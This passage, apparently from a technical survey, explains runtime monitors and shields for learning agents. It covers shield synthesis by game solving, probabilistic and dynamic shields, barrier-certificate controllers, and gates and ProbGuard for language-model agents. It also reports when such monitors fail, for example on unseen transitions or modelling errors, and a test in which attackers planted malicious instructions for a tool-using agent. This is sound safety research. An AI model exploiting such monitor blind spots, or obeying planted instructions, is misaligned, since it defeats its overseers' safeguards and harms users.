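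An enforcer is also limited by events it can observe but not block, such as the passage of time. It can measure whether a server answers within three seconds, but it cannot stop the three seconds from passing. Basin and colleagues distinguish such events from controllable actions and work out which policies remain enforceable. An enforcer that can only block actions can enforce a safety property only if no uncontrollable event can violate the property after an acceptable run.

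WiseML's rule that the light is on whenever the agent detects a switch fails this test. In the paper's example grid the light is off at the start, so the agent can break the rule for one step just by coming across the switch, even if it toggles the switch at once. The experiments ran without trouble, so the program presumably checked something narrower, perhaps only that the agent did not turn the light off.

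When an uncontrollable event can break a rule, the designer can sometimes replace the rule with a stronger one that leaves the agent able to respond. In the example of the car and the wall, the stronger rule was to keep at least the stopping distance from the wall. Finding such a rule automatically requires looking ahead at the environment's possible moves, which shield synthesis does by solving a game.

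### Rules that conflict

WiseML's envelope has to issue an action that satisfies every active monitor, but such an action may not exist. Suppose a designer adds an evacuation rule to the grid: whenever an alarm sounds, the agent moves forward. The water monitor always permits the agent to turn, toggle or wait, and the alarm monitor always permits it to move forward. But if the alarm sounds while the agent is facing water, no action satisfies both. WiseML's two response rules avoid this conflict because both prescribe "toggle".

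Testing the rules in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose that, in some state, one rule permits only turning left or right, another only turning right or waiting, and a third only turning left or waiting. Any two of these rules share a permitted action, but no action satisfies all three.

Separate monitors can also detect a conflict too late. Suppose an alarm requires the agent to move at the next step, while a closing door requires it to stand still. If both events happen at once, each monitor's verdict is inconclusive because the agent could still obey that monitor's rule, even though no continuation obeys both rules. A monitor generated from the conjunction of the two formulas reports "false" immediately, one step before either separate monitor could. Combining monitors takes more memory, since five monitors with three states each can produce up to 3^5 = 243 combined states,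 but the increase is small for a rule set like WiseML's.

Even the combined monitor is not enough for an enforcer, because once the alarm has sounded and the door has started to close, the agent can no longer obey both rules. Either the enforcer has to keep the agent out of situations where this could happen, or the designer has to decide which rule takes priority. Whether the alarm can sound while the agent is facing water depends on the environment and cannot be determined from the formulas.

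### Gates for tool-using agents

Ray studies enforcement for agents built on language models, which send emails, move money and edit files through software tools. A "gate" inspects each proposed action before it takes effect, then allows, blocks or replaces it. Ray asks that the gate be sound, meaning that it never lets a run break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The gate should also be transparent, meaning that it never alters an action if the agent's proposed run complies with the policy.

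The main theorem is that a gate can provide both guarantees exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognize which finite runs are still acceptable. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite state machine, registers that store data such as an address, and counters, including separate ones for each recipient. This is enough to cap the money sent to each recipient per day, or to forbid sending anything after the user revokes access.

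One direction of the proof is constructive. The gate simulates the machine that recognizes acceptable runs and blocks any action that would make it reject. For the other direction, suppose that a policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run that, at every finite point, could still turn out to comply. A transparent gate must therefore allow each action in the run, and so it allows the whole run. Under the payment rule, for example, the gate must allow the payment because a confirmation may follow, but the agent may then never confirm. Since the payment is irreversible, the gate cannot hold it back as an edit automaton would. Letting the gate substitute actions does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

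Ray also considers whether a program can check the policies themselves. One basic check is whether a policy ever forbids anything, since a policy that never does is probably a mistake. If policies may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can answer this question for every policy, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem for a simple type of computer. An algorithm can answer it for every policy if counters only increase, the policy compares them only with fixed constants, and the rules for different recipients do not interact. The algorithm can then ignore how far a counter has gone past its cap and follow only one recipient, because one is enough to break a cap. The daily limit and the revocation rule meet these restrictions.

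These mathematical proofs are relevant only where their assumptions hold. One assumption is that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world and so can never break the policy. This is plausible when the blocked action is sending an email. The assumption also removes the conflicts described above, because every gate always allows doing nothing. But when a car is moving towards a wall, doing nothing has consequences, so the theorem does not apply in this form.

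The assumption also changes what it means to require an immediate response. If a confirmation must immediately follow every payment, Ray's gate can block everything except the confirmation. An agent that never confirms then stays blocked forever, and the payment stays unconfirmed. Ray's definition does not count this as a violation, because blocked steps are not part of the run, although a user might consider it one.

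The theorem also assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal information?" In practice, a language model often has to judge this, and it will sometimes be wrong. Ray therefore replaces the absolute guarantee with a statistical one, which holds if violations during deployment resemble those in the calibration data. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below δ over H steps, one version of the method limits the chance of missing a violation at each step to δ/H. For a 20-step run and a 5% target, the limit is 0.25% per step.

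Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a target miss rate of 5% on a single decision, the method blocked every instruction for every judge. This probably has more to do with the sample than with the judges. Each calibration used half of the data, or about 17 violations, and the standard form of the method cannot certify a miss rate as low as 5% with fewer than 19, even for a perfect judge. The results at a 10% target are more informative. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

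Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker had planted malicious instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates. The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. The agent continues after a blocked call and may propose something it would not otherwise have tried, so a gate's error rate on recorded runs does not determine how safe the agent will be with the gate in place.

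## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A monitor generated from a formula has no information about how the environment behaves, so it cannot detect when the agent is about to lose its last chance to satisfy the formula. A shield uses a model of the environment to detect this. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues first computed shields for reactive systems, which are programs or circuits that respond continuously to their inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

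### Solving the game

Computing a shield requires an abstract model of the environment and a safety specification, written as a state machine like the monitors built from LTL formulas. The model lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. It may include events that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. It can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

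Combining the two machines gives a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that can follow state s after action a. The computation finds the states from which the agent can win:

1. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states.
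2. Let Wᵢ₊₁ contain each state s in Wᵢ that has at least one action a for which all of Post(s, a) lies in Wᵢ. Delete the other states.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing, and call the remaining set W.

The computation ends because there are finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one. Each state left in W has an action guaranteed to lead to a state in W, so W is a controlled invariant set.

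W is also the largest controlled invariant set. Let C be any controlled invariant set. All its states are safe, so C lies inside W₀. If C lies inside Wᵢ, then every state in C has an action that stays in C and therefore in Wᵢ, so the next round deletes nothing from C. By induction, C lies inside W. Könighofer and colleagues compute the same set from the opposite direction. They start with the unsafe states and repeatedly add any state from which the environment can force the game into the growing set. This takes time proportional to the size of the model.

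The shield permits action a in state s exactly when all of Post(s, a) lies in W.

### A corridor with ice

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with water in cell 5. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Cells 3 and 4 are icy, and on ice the agent slides one cell towards the water whichever action it chooses. The designer's only rule is that the agent must never enter cell 5.

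| Round | Cells at the start of the round | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Every action leads to cell 5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Every action leads to cell 4, which is gone |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | None | The agent can stay in each cell |

The shield must therefore forbid "right" in cell 2. A monitor that checks only one step ahead permits this move and the next one, because cells 3 and 4 are both dry. It predicts the fall into the water only once the agent is in cell 4, where no action can prevent it.

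The designer wrote "never enter cell 5", and the computation produced the stronger condition "never leave cells 0 to 2", which the agent can always satisfy if it starts in one of those cells. This automates part of the work that Mallozzi and colleagues left open, since a person no longer has to work out how far from the water the agent must stop. But a person still has to write the original rule and know that the ice is slippery. If the agent starts in cell 3, no shield exists. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible.

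### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its new setting for at least three seconds after each change.

The resulting game has 602 states, and solving it gives two limits that nobody specified. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

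The state of the game must also include recent valve changes, because the water level alone doesn't determine whether the tank is safe. A level of 97 litres is safe if the valve is closed, but not if it has just opened, since the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close.

The shield interferes as little as possible given the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the run so far, that action would have a nonzero chance of ending in a violation whatever the agent did next. This guarantee is relative to the model, so if the corridor model wrongly marked cell 2 as icy, the shield would keep the agent out of cell 2 unnecessarily.

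The opposite error, in which the model rules out something that can happen, is more dangerous. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so if it observes something the model rules out, the game moves to a state that counts as a win for the agent. From then on, the shield permits every action, so it stops providing any protection as soon as it detects a modelling error. A designer who wants an alarm or an emergency stop instead has to add one.

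### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it decides. In cell 2 of the corridor, the list is "left" and "stay". A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so if the agent chooses "right" in cell 2, the shield might replace it with "stay".

Preemptive shields require a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that can handle this. Post-posed shields work with any learning algorithm, and even with an already trained policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

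A shield's corrections make rewards harder to interpret. Suppose that the agent proposes "right", the shield executes "stay", and the environment returns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the agent's estimate for "right". The first penalizes "right", so the agent learns to avoid it without ever executing it. The second assigns "right" the reward for staying, so the agent may keep proposing it forever. Neither guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to remain in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed.

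The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the top choices are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for all of them in a single step.

A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes also converges with a shield that never changes, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This argument assumes that the agent can see any information the shield stores, such as the time since the valve last changed.

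### What the first experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks:

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | No negative rewards, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No negative rewards, and faster learning |
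| Car in an arena of 480 × 480 pixels | Do not hit a wall | 2 s | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | Not reported | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | The level and valve rules above | Under 1 s | The same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

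The lack of violations is weak evidence about how shields would perform in the real world, because the theorem guarantees no violations whenever the model is correct. The model was exact in both grids. In *Seaquest*, the shield got its inputs, such as the submarine's depth and oxygen, directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen. This assumes perfect perception, as WiseML did.

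In the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse routes. This suggests that penalising every blocked action, as WiseML did, can distort the task even when the shield has already made the penalties unnecessary for safety. In the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the maximum reward. However, these small tasks are not enough to show that shields speed up learning in general.

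### When some risk is unavoidable

The game treats the environment as an opponent, so the probability of an outcome makes no difference. The computation would still delete cells 3 and 4 if the ice carried the agent towards the water only 10% of the time and the agent otherwise moved as it chose. This is reasonable if drowning is unacceptable at any probability, but a drone could never take off if it had to be safe against every conceivable movement of other aircraft.

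A probabilistic shield permits limited risk. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of taking it is at most ε. They use a finite horizon because an event with even a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen in an endless run.

In the corridor, the agent minimises its risk on the ice by always trying to move left. If r₃ and r₄ are its chances of eventually drowning from cells 3 and 4, then

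r₃ = 0.1 × r₄ and r₄ = 0.1 + 0.9 × r₃

The solution is r₃ ≈ 1.1% and r₄ ≈ 11.0%. With ε = 5% and a long horizon, the shield permits "right" in cell 2, which leads to a risk of 1.1%. It forbids "right" in cell 3, which leads to a risk of 11%.

The agent can still slip from cell 3 into cell 4, where even the best action carries a risk above 5%. With a fixed threshold, the shield then blocks every action. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes probabilistic shields by Jansen and others that can use either a fixed threshold or one relative to the best available action. A relative threshold always allows at least one action, although that action may be dangerous.

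A run can also exceed the risk limit even if every action passes the test. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a total limit of 10%. At each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to disaster with probability 10%. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If the agent survives, the same reasoning permits B again. An agent that always chooses B meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

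The shield could instead track the risks the agent has already taken and permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues consider this hard to compute and conservative, since it restricts the agent because of dangers the agent has already survived. They prefer the test that ignores past risks. This test guarantees only that the agent can still keep its future risk within the limit, which is much weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole run.

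### The cost of large models

Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, but each feature added to the model multiplies the number of states. One robot on a 10 × 10 grid has 100 possible positions, and four robots have 100⁴, or 100 million, joint positions.

Complex systems often have few critical safety rules, and these are relatively easy to specify. Bloem and colleagues argued that shields should scale well for this reason. But the shield for a learning agent also needs a model of the environment, which contributes most of the states. Designers can leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the temperature or the agent's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states but warn that real applications may need far more.

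Two other approaches reduce the work of computing a shield. For several agents, ElSayed-Aly and others proposed separate shields for subsets of the agents. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues also describes online shielding, which analyses only the next n steps and runs between the agent's decisions. This avoids storing a verdict for every state, but there is no upper limit on how long the analysis takes. Online shielding therefore suits an agent that can safely wait for the analysis to finish, which a moving car often cannot do.

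A short horizon can also miss danger. In the corridor with fully slippery ice, an agent that moves right from cell 2 is still dry in cell 4 after two steps, so a shield that looks only two steps ahead allows the move. The shield needs three steps of lookahead, and one more for each additional icy cell. Giacobbe and others used a bounded horizon to build shields for 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games. According to the same survey, their agents were the safest available for those games at the time.

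None of these approaches gives a finite list of states for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Continuous systems like this usually need an invariant and a backup controller found by other means.

### Learning the model during training

All the shields above need a model before training starts. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn the model from the agent's own experience and update the shield as it grows. The method works as follows:

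1. Record the actions of the agent, the observable moves of the environment, and what happened after each.
2. Arrange the records in a tree, with one node for each history.
3. Merge nodes whose recorded futures do not contradict each other, so that different histories can lead to the same state.
4. Combine the resulting state machine with the safety specification, solve the game, and install the new shield.
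5. Continue training, and repeat the process regularly.

Merging allows the shield to generalise. If the agent reaches the same cell by two routes and drowns after taking one of them, the shield can warn about the other. The standard algorithm, RPNI, merges two nodes unless the data contain a contradiction. Early in training, when there is little data, this produces many false matches, and the shield may block useful actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the data contain a long enough sequence of identical events after both.

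The shield also needs a rule for actions the agent has never tried. If it treated them as unsafe, it would forbid everything at the start and the agent would learn nothing, so it treats any unseen transition as leading to a safe state.

In the corridor with fully slippery ice, this means that the agent has to drown before the shield can protect it. Suppose the learned states match the cells exactly. The shield cannot rule out cell 4 until the agent has drowned after trying each of the three actions there, and it cannot rule out cell 3 until the agent has tried all three there as well. The agent therefore drowns three times before the shield forbids "right" in cell 2 if each run tries new actions in both cells, and five times if it tests one cell after the other.

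Waga and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the specification if the learned model it is computed from covers everything the real system can do. They also argue that the data will eventually suffice for this if the agent explores every permitted action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. Until then, a single unseen transition can break the guarantee. For example, if an opponent in the grid makes a dangerous move once in 10,000 steps, the shield does not protect against that move until the agent has experienced it. Afterwards, the shield treats the move as always possible, however rare it is.

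Experiments on seven tasks compared dynamic shielding with an unshielded agent and with "safe padding", an earlier method that also learns a model and keeps the agent away from the edges of dangerous areas. For each task, 30 controllers were trained with each method. Dynamic shielding had the fewest unsafe training episodes on average in every task, but the benefit varied widely. In a car-racing game, it reduced unsafe episodes by about 77% compared with no shield and by about 70% compared with safe padding. In a small grid with a randomly moving robot, it reduced them only from about 6,996 to 5,623.

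Dynamic shielding had mixed effects on the trained policies. In a taxi task, the shielded policies completed every test episode safely, compared with 57% for the unshielded ones. In the small grid, the shielded policies did worse, with 73% compared with 80%. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. Dynamic shielding also added up to two and a half hours to training.

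The method needs less human input than a conventional shield, but a person still has to define the unsafe events and choose the observations from which the algorithm learns. In the car-racing game, for example, the shield used the colours of certain pixels to determine whether the road curved left or right. The algorithm also assumes that the same moves always have the same effect, so the researchers removed from the tasks any randomness that the shield could not observe as a move of the environment.

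### When the monitor cannot see the state

A shield that permits actions based on the agent's cell is of little use if the monitor does not know which cell that is. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. In one example, an autonomous plane uses a camera to watch for vehicles on the runway. The monitor has noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions and must decide whether the collision risk is high enough to abort the landing.

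The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next and the probability of each observation in each state. It receives only the observations. From these, it works out how likely each hidden state is and estimates the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

Learning the probabilities from limited data introduces errors, so Skurka and colleagues replace each one with an interval. The data are simulated runs in which the true states are known. Each interval starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as the state appears in more runs. Suppose that an interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99, and that this initial guess counts as much as 10 observations. If the system visits the state 20 times without making a particular transition, the new upper limit is

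(10 × 0.99 + 0) / (10 + 20) = 0.33

After 1,000 such visits, the limit is about 0.01. If the system never visits the state, the limit remains at 0.99. A second part of the algorithm finds observation sequences whose estimated risk is still very uncertain and collects more runs near them.

The monitor then reports the highest risk that any combination of values within the intervals can produce. Suppose fog makes cells 2 and 3 of the corridor look alike, and the intervals give a 5% to 20% chance that the agent is in cell 3. If the agent would stay put in cell 2 but cannot escape the ice in cell 3, the monitor reports a risk of 20%.

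Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The ideal monitor uses the true probabilities but has the same limited observations, so it can also be wrong. They also prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit. Neither theorem guarantees that the intervals contain the true probabilities after any particular number of runs.

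Unlike in dynamic shielding, a lack of data about a transition raises the reported risk, because the upper limit on its probability stays above zero as long as the model lists it as possible. But a person has to list the possible transitions beforehand, for example from the laws of physics. If the list omits a transition that can occur, the model assigns it zero probability however much data arrive, and the guarantee no longer applies.

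The experiments support this use of intervals. On a task in which one robot tracks another, a monitor with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the test sequences, though usually by a small amount. The interval monitor almost never underestimated it. A second test deliberately included states that were extremely unlikely to appear in the data. There, the monitor with single probabilities sometimes rated high-risk situations as low-risk, while the interval monitor overestimated the risk.

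The results were worse when some state variables were withheld. In a simplified snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk in a significant number of cases. On the airport models with about 10,000 states or more, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, so it is not yet clear how well the approach scales.

The result is also a monitor rather than a shield. Its model describes how the whole system behaves under the current controller, so the learned probabilities may no longer be accurate if further training changes the agent's policy.

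### ProbGuard: predicting what a language-model agent will do

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents built on language models. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen doesn't break the rule at first, but the risk of breaking it grows as the robot takes on other errands.

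To use ProbGuard, an expert first chooses a set of true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is one state. ProbGuard records the agent's runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. For example, 31 of the 184 transitions from the state where the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state but doesn't represent the agent's choice of action separately.

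While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. For example, with θ = 0.9 and an estimated probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the risky transition. The agent still chooses what to do next, so the warning cannot enforce the rule. ProbGuard can also stop the agent instead of warning it.

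Wang and colleagues first tested the prediction method on Apollo, a driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written rules rather than a language model. They used seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and learned a separate chain for each from 30 recorded runs. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in every scenario. With θ = 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless to a system that updates its decisions every 0.1 seconds. With θ = 0.7, the range was 0.77 to 38.66 seconds. The claim that there were no false alarms applies only to θ = 0.3. The results are also weak evidence of how the method would perform in unfamiliar situations, since each chain was learned from runs of the same scenario it was tested on.

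For household tasks, the agent used GPT-4o-mini. Adding warnings to its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. The strictest setting, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

ProbGuard has two ways of handling a transition that never appears in the data. The default method adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and appears 50 times, a successor that never followed it receives a probability of 1/53, or about 1.9%. With enough data, this method guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true value.

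The amount of data required grows with the square of a number that measures how much small errors in individual transitions affect the final estimate. In the driving tests this number was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because a car tends to remain in the same state for many steps. This multiplies the required number of visits to each state by at least 10¹⁴. Wang and colleagues therefore used the observed frequencies without the imaginary observations, which allows a narrower guarantee with less data. They acknowledge that 30 runs are too few to formally certify even this narrower guarantee.

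This second method assigns zero probability to any unseen transition. A hazard that occurs in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of 30 runs. The chain then gives it zero probability, and the monitor may report that the agent is safe while the agent is heading towards the hazard.

Even an accurate chain only predicts behaviour like that in the runs it was learned from. A warning in the prompt is meant to change what the agent does, so the chain's probabilities may not describe the agent's behaviour afterwards. They may also be wrong if a developer replaces the underlying language model. ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update the chain while monitoring, so the developer would have to record new runs and learn the chain again.

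## Finding an invariant and a backup controller together

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for systems with infinitely many states, such as a balancing pole. The method searches for a simple controller together with an inductive invariant that proves the controller safe, and the pair then serves as a monitor for a neural network. A person supplies the equations of motion, the starting states and the unsafe states. The method uses these to produce both the stronger condition and the program that enforces it, which Mallozzi and colleagues had left open in their work that same year.

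### Fitting a simple program to the network

The main example is an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller must keep upright. Its state consists of the angle η, in degrees, and the angular velocity ω, in degrees per second. Both start between −20 and 20, and the state is unsafe if either reaches −90 or 90. Every 0.01 seconds, a trained network sets how hard to push.

Zhu and colleagues found that the best network verifiers of the time could not prove such a controller safe over an unlimited run. They therefore fit a much simpler program to the network, with only two unknown numbers:

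P(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω

The fitting is a random search:

1. Set θ₁ and θ₂ to zero.
2. Choose a small random change to both numbers. Simulate one program with the change added and another with it subtracted.
3. Score each program along its own run. Every safe state costs the squared difference between the program's action and the network's, and every unsafe state costs a large fixed penalty.
4. Move θ₁ and θ₂ towards the program with the better score, in proportion to the gap between the scores. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers settle.

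The search compares the program with the network on states that the program reaches, which may differ from those the network reaches. A program that matched the network only on states from the network's own runs might behave badly after its first small error.

For the pendulum, the search produced P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω. If the pole leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative, so the program pushes left.

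Zhu and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning to train the two numbers directly, without the network, on a version of the task that limited the push to between −1 and 1. Many attempts failed to produce a safe program, but the search quickly found one when it used the network as a guide.

### Searching for a barrier certificate

The program is simple enough to verify, but the proof still needs an inductive invariant. Zhu and colleagues look for one in the form of a barrier certificate, a technique that Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced for control systems in 2004. The certificate is a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

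- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form the inductive invariant.

For example, suppose a system has one variable, x, which drifts away from zero unless something pushes it back. Its next value is x′ = 1.1x + 0.1a, where a is the push. The starting states are those with |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2. Under the program a = −3x, the next state is x′ = 0.8x. The function E(x) = x² − 2 then meets all three conditions. It is at least 2 on unsafe states and at most −1 on starting states, and at each step it changes by 0.64x² − x² = −0.36x². The invariant is the set of states with |x| ≤ √2, or about 1.41.

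To find such a function automatically, the user chooses a maximum degree for a polynomial, and a solver searches for its coefficients. A polynomial with two variables and degree 4 has 15 terms. The solver proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In the example, the amount by which E falls is 0.36x² = (0.6x)². The search is efficient because any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so the valid coefficients form a convex set.

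If the solver finds nothing, the program may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no invariant that can be written as a polynomial of the chosen degree.

### When the proof fails

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a loop that proposes a candidate, checks it, and uses any failure to choose the next candidate. Usually the check returns a concrete case in which the candidate goes wrong. A failed search for a polynomial provides no such case, so Zhu and colleagues use a starting state that no proof covers yet:

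1. Pick a starting state that lies outside every invariant found so far.
2. Draw a box around it, at first large enough to contain all the starting states.
3. Fit a program for the starting states in the box and search for a certificate.
4. If the search fails, halve the box and repeat step 3.
5. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant. Return to step 1 unless the stored invariants already cover every starting state.

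The paper demonstrates the loop on a Duffing oscillator with position x and velocity y, where ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a. The system starts with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2, and both values must stay between −5 and 5. The loop first succeeded with the program 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate of degree 4. That certificate is about 1,129 at the starting state (2.249, 2), so its invariant does not include this state. The loop then fitted a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose certificate is about −164 there. Together, the two invariants cover all the starting states.

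The combined controller runs the first program on the list whose invariant contains the current state. This is safe because each program keeps the system inside its own invariant. The controller switches programs only if the state enters an invariant earlier on the list, and the new program then keeps the state there.

The loop may run forever, because the box can keep shrinking around a starting state from which no program of the chosen form is safe.

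### Switching between the network and the program

The proof covers the pendulum only when the simple program controls it. The network may choose different actions and reach states that the program would avoid, so Zhu and colleagues check the network's actions while the system runs. At each step, the monitor uses the equations of motion to predict the state s′ that would follow the network's action. If E(s′) ≤ 0, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the program acts instead.

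Suppose the current state lies in the invariant. If the network acts, the monitor has already checked that the next state lies in the invariant, and if the program acts, the third condition guarantees it. So the run stays safe whatever the network proposes. The invariant is therefore a controlled invariant set, and the program supplies a safe action for every state in the set.

In the one-variable system, suppose x = 1.2 and the network proposes a push of 2. The next state would be 1.32 + 0.2 = 1.52, which is outside the invariant, so the monitor instead applies the program's push of −3.6, and x moves to 0.96.

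This intervention was unnecessary, because the program could also have brought the system back from 1.52. The function x² − c is a valid certificate for any 1 ≤ c < 4, and c = 3.9 would have let the network act. The game-solving method for finite models returns the largest controlled invariant set, whereas this search returns whichever certificate the solver finds for one program. A shield built this way can therefore interfere more than safety requires.

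### The pendulum with tighter limits

With the 90° limits, the program never had to override the network in simulation. Zhu and colleagues then tightened both limits to 30°, which might suit a Segway that must not swing far. They kept the network, which had been trained without the tighter limits, and synthesized a new program and a new invariant.

In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times without the shield and never with it. The program overrode the network in 414 of 5 million decisions, or 0.00828%.

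As with the earlier shields, the theorem already rules out violations, so observing none mainly checks that the code is correct. The number of overrides is more informative because the theorem doesn't limit it. The shield intervened about ten times for every violation that occurred without it, which amounts to few interventions because violations were so rare.

### Results on fifteen systems

The full evaluation covers fifteen control problems, again with 1,000 simulated runs each. Most of the networks have two hidden layers with 240 and 200 neurons. The pendulum's angle limit here is 23°. "Programs" is the number of simple programs the loop needed to cover the starting states, and "overhead" is the extra running time the shield adds.

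| System | Variables | Failures without the shield | Programs | Synthesis time | Overhead | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simpler systems | 2–4 | 0 | 1 each | 41–168 s | 2.03–8.71% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 67 s | 6.41% | 185 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.65% | 65 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 5.62% | 1,799 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 4.66% | 236 |
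| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 183 s | 8.65% | 64 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 3.17% | 8 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.05% | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 21.31% | 93,703 |

The shields prevented every failure. On seven systems, however, the network never failed even without a shield, so the shield had no failures to prevent. Results on those seven show that synthesis works on easy problems but provide little evidence that shields prevent failures.

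Synthesis took at most about 20 minutes, and the number of variables does not explain the differences in time. The two-variable pendulum took longer than the 18-variable oscillator because the pendulum's tight limit meant the loop had to find three separate programs.

In the last two rows, the network was often unsafe. In the eight-car platoon, it frequently proposed another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row. In the oscillator, the program overrode almost 2% of all decisions. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the rest to the fitting step, where the large penalty for unsafe states had made the program more cautious than the network.

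Since the simple program is provably safe, a designer could discard the network and run the program alone, but performance would suffer. On average, the pole on a cart took 681 steps to settle with the shielded network and 1,913 with the program alone. For the self-driving car, the figures were 146 and 514. The gap was small on some of the simpler systems, such as the DC motor (11.9 steps against 12.2), where the network's advantage hardly justifies the work of shielding it.

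### What the guarantee depends on

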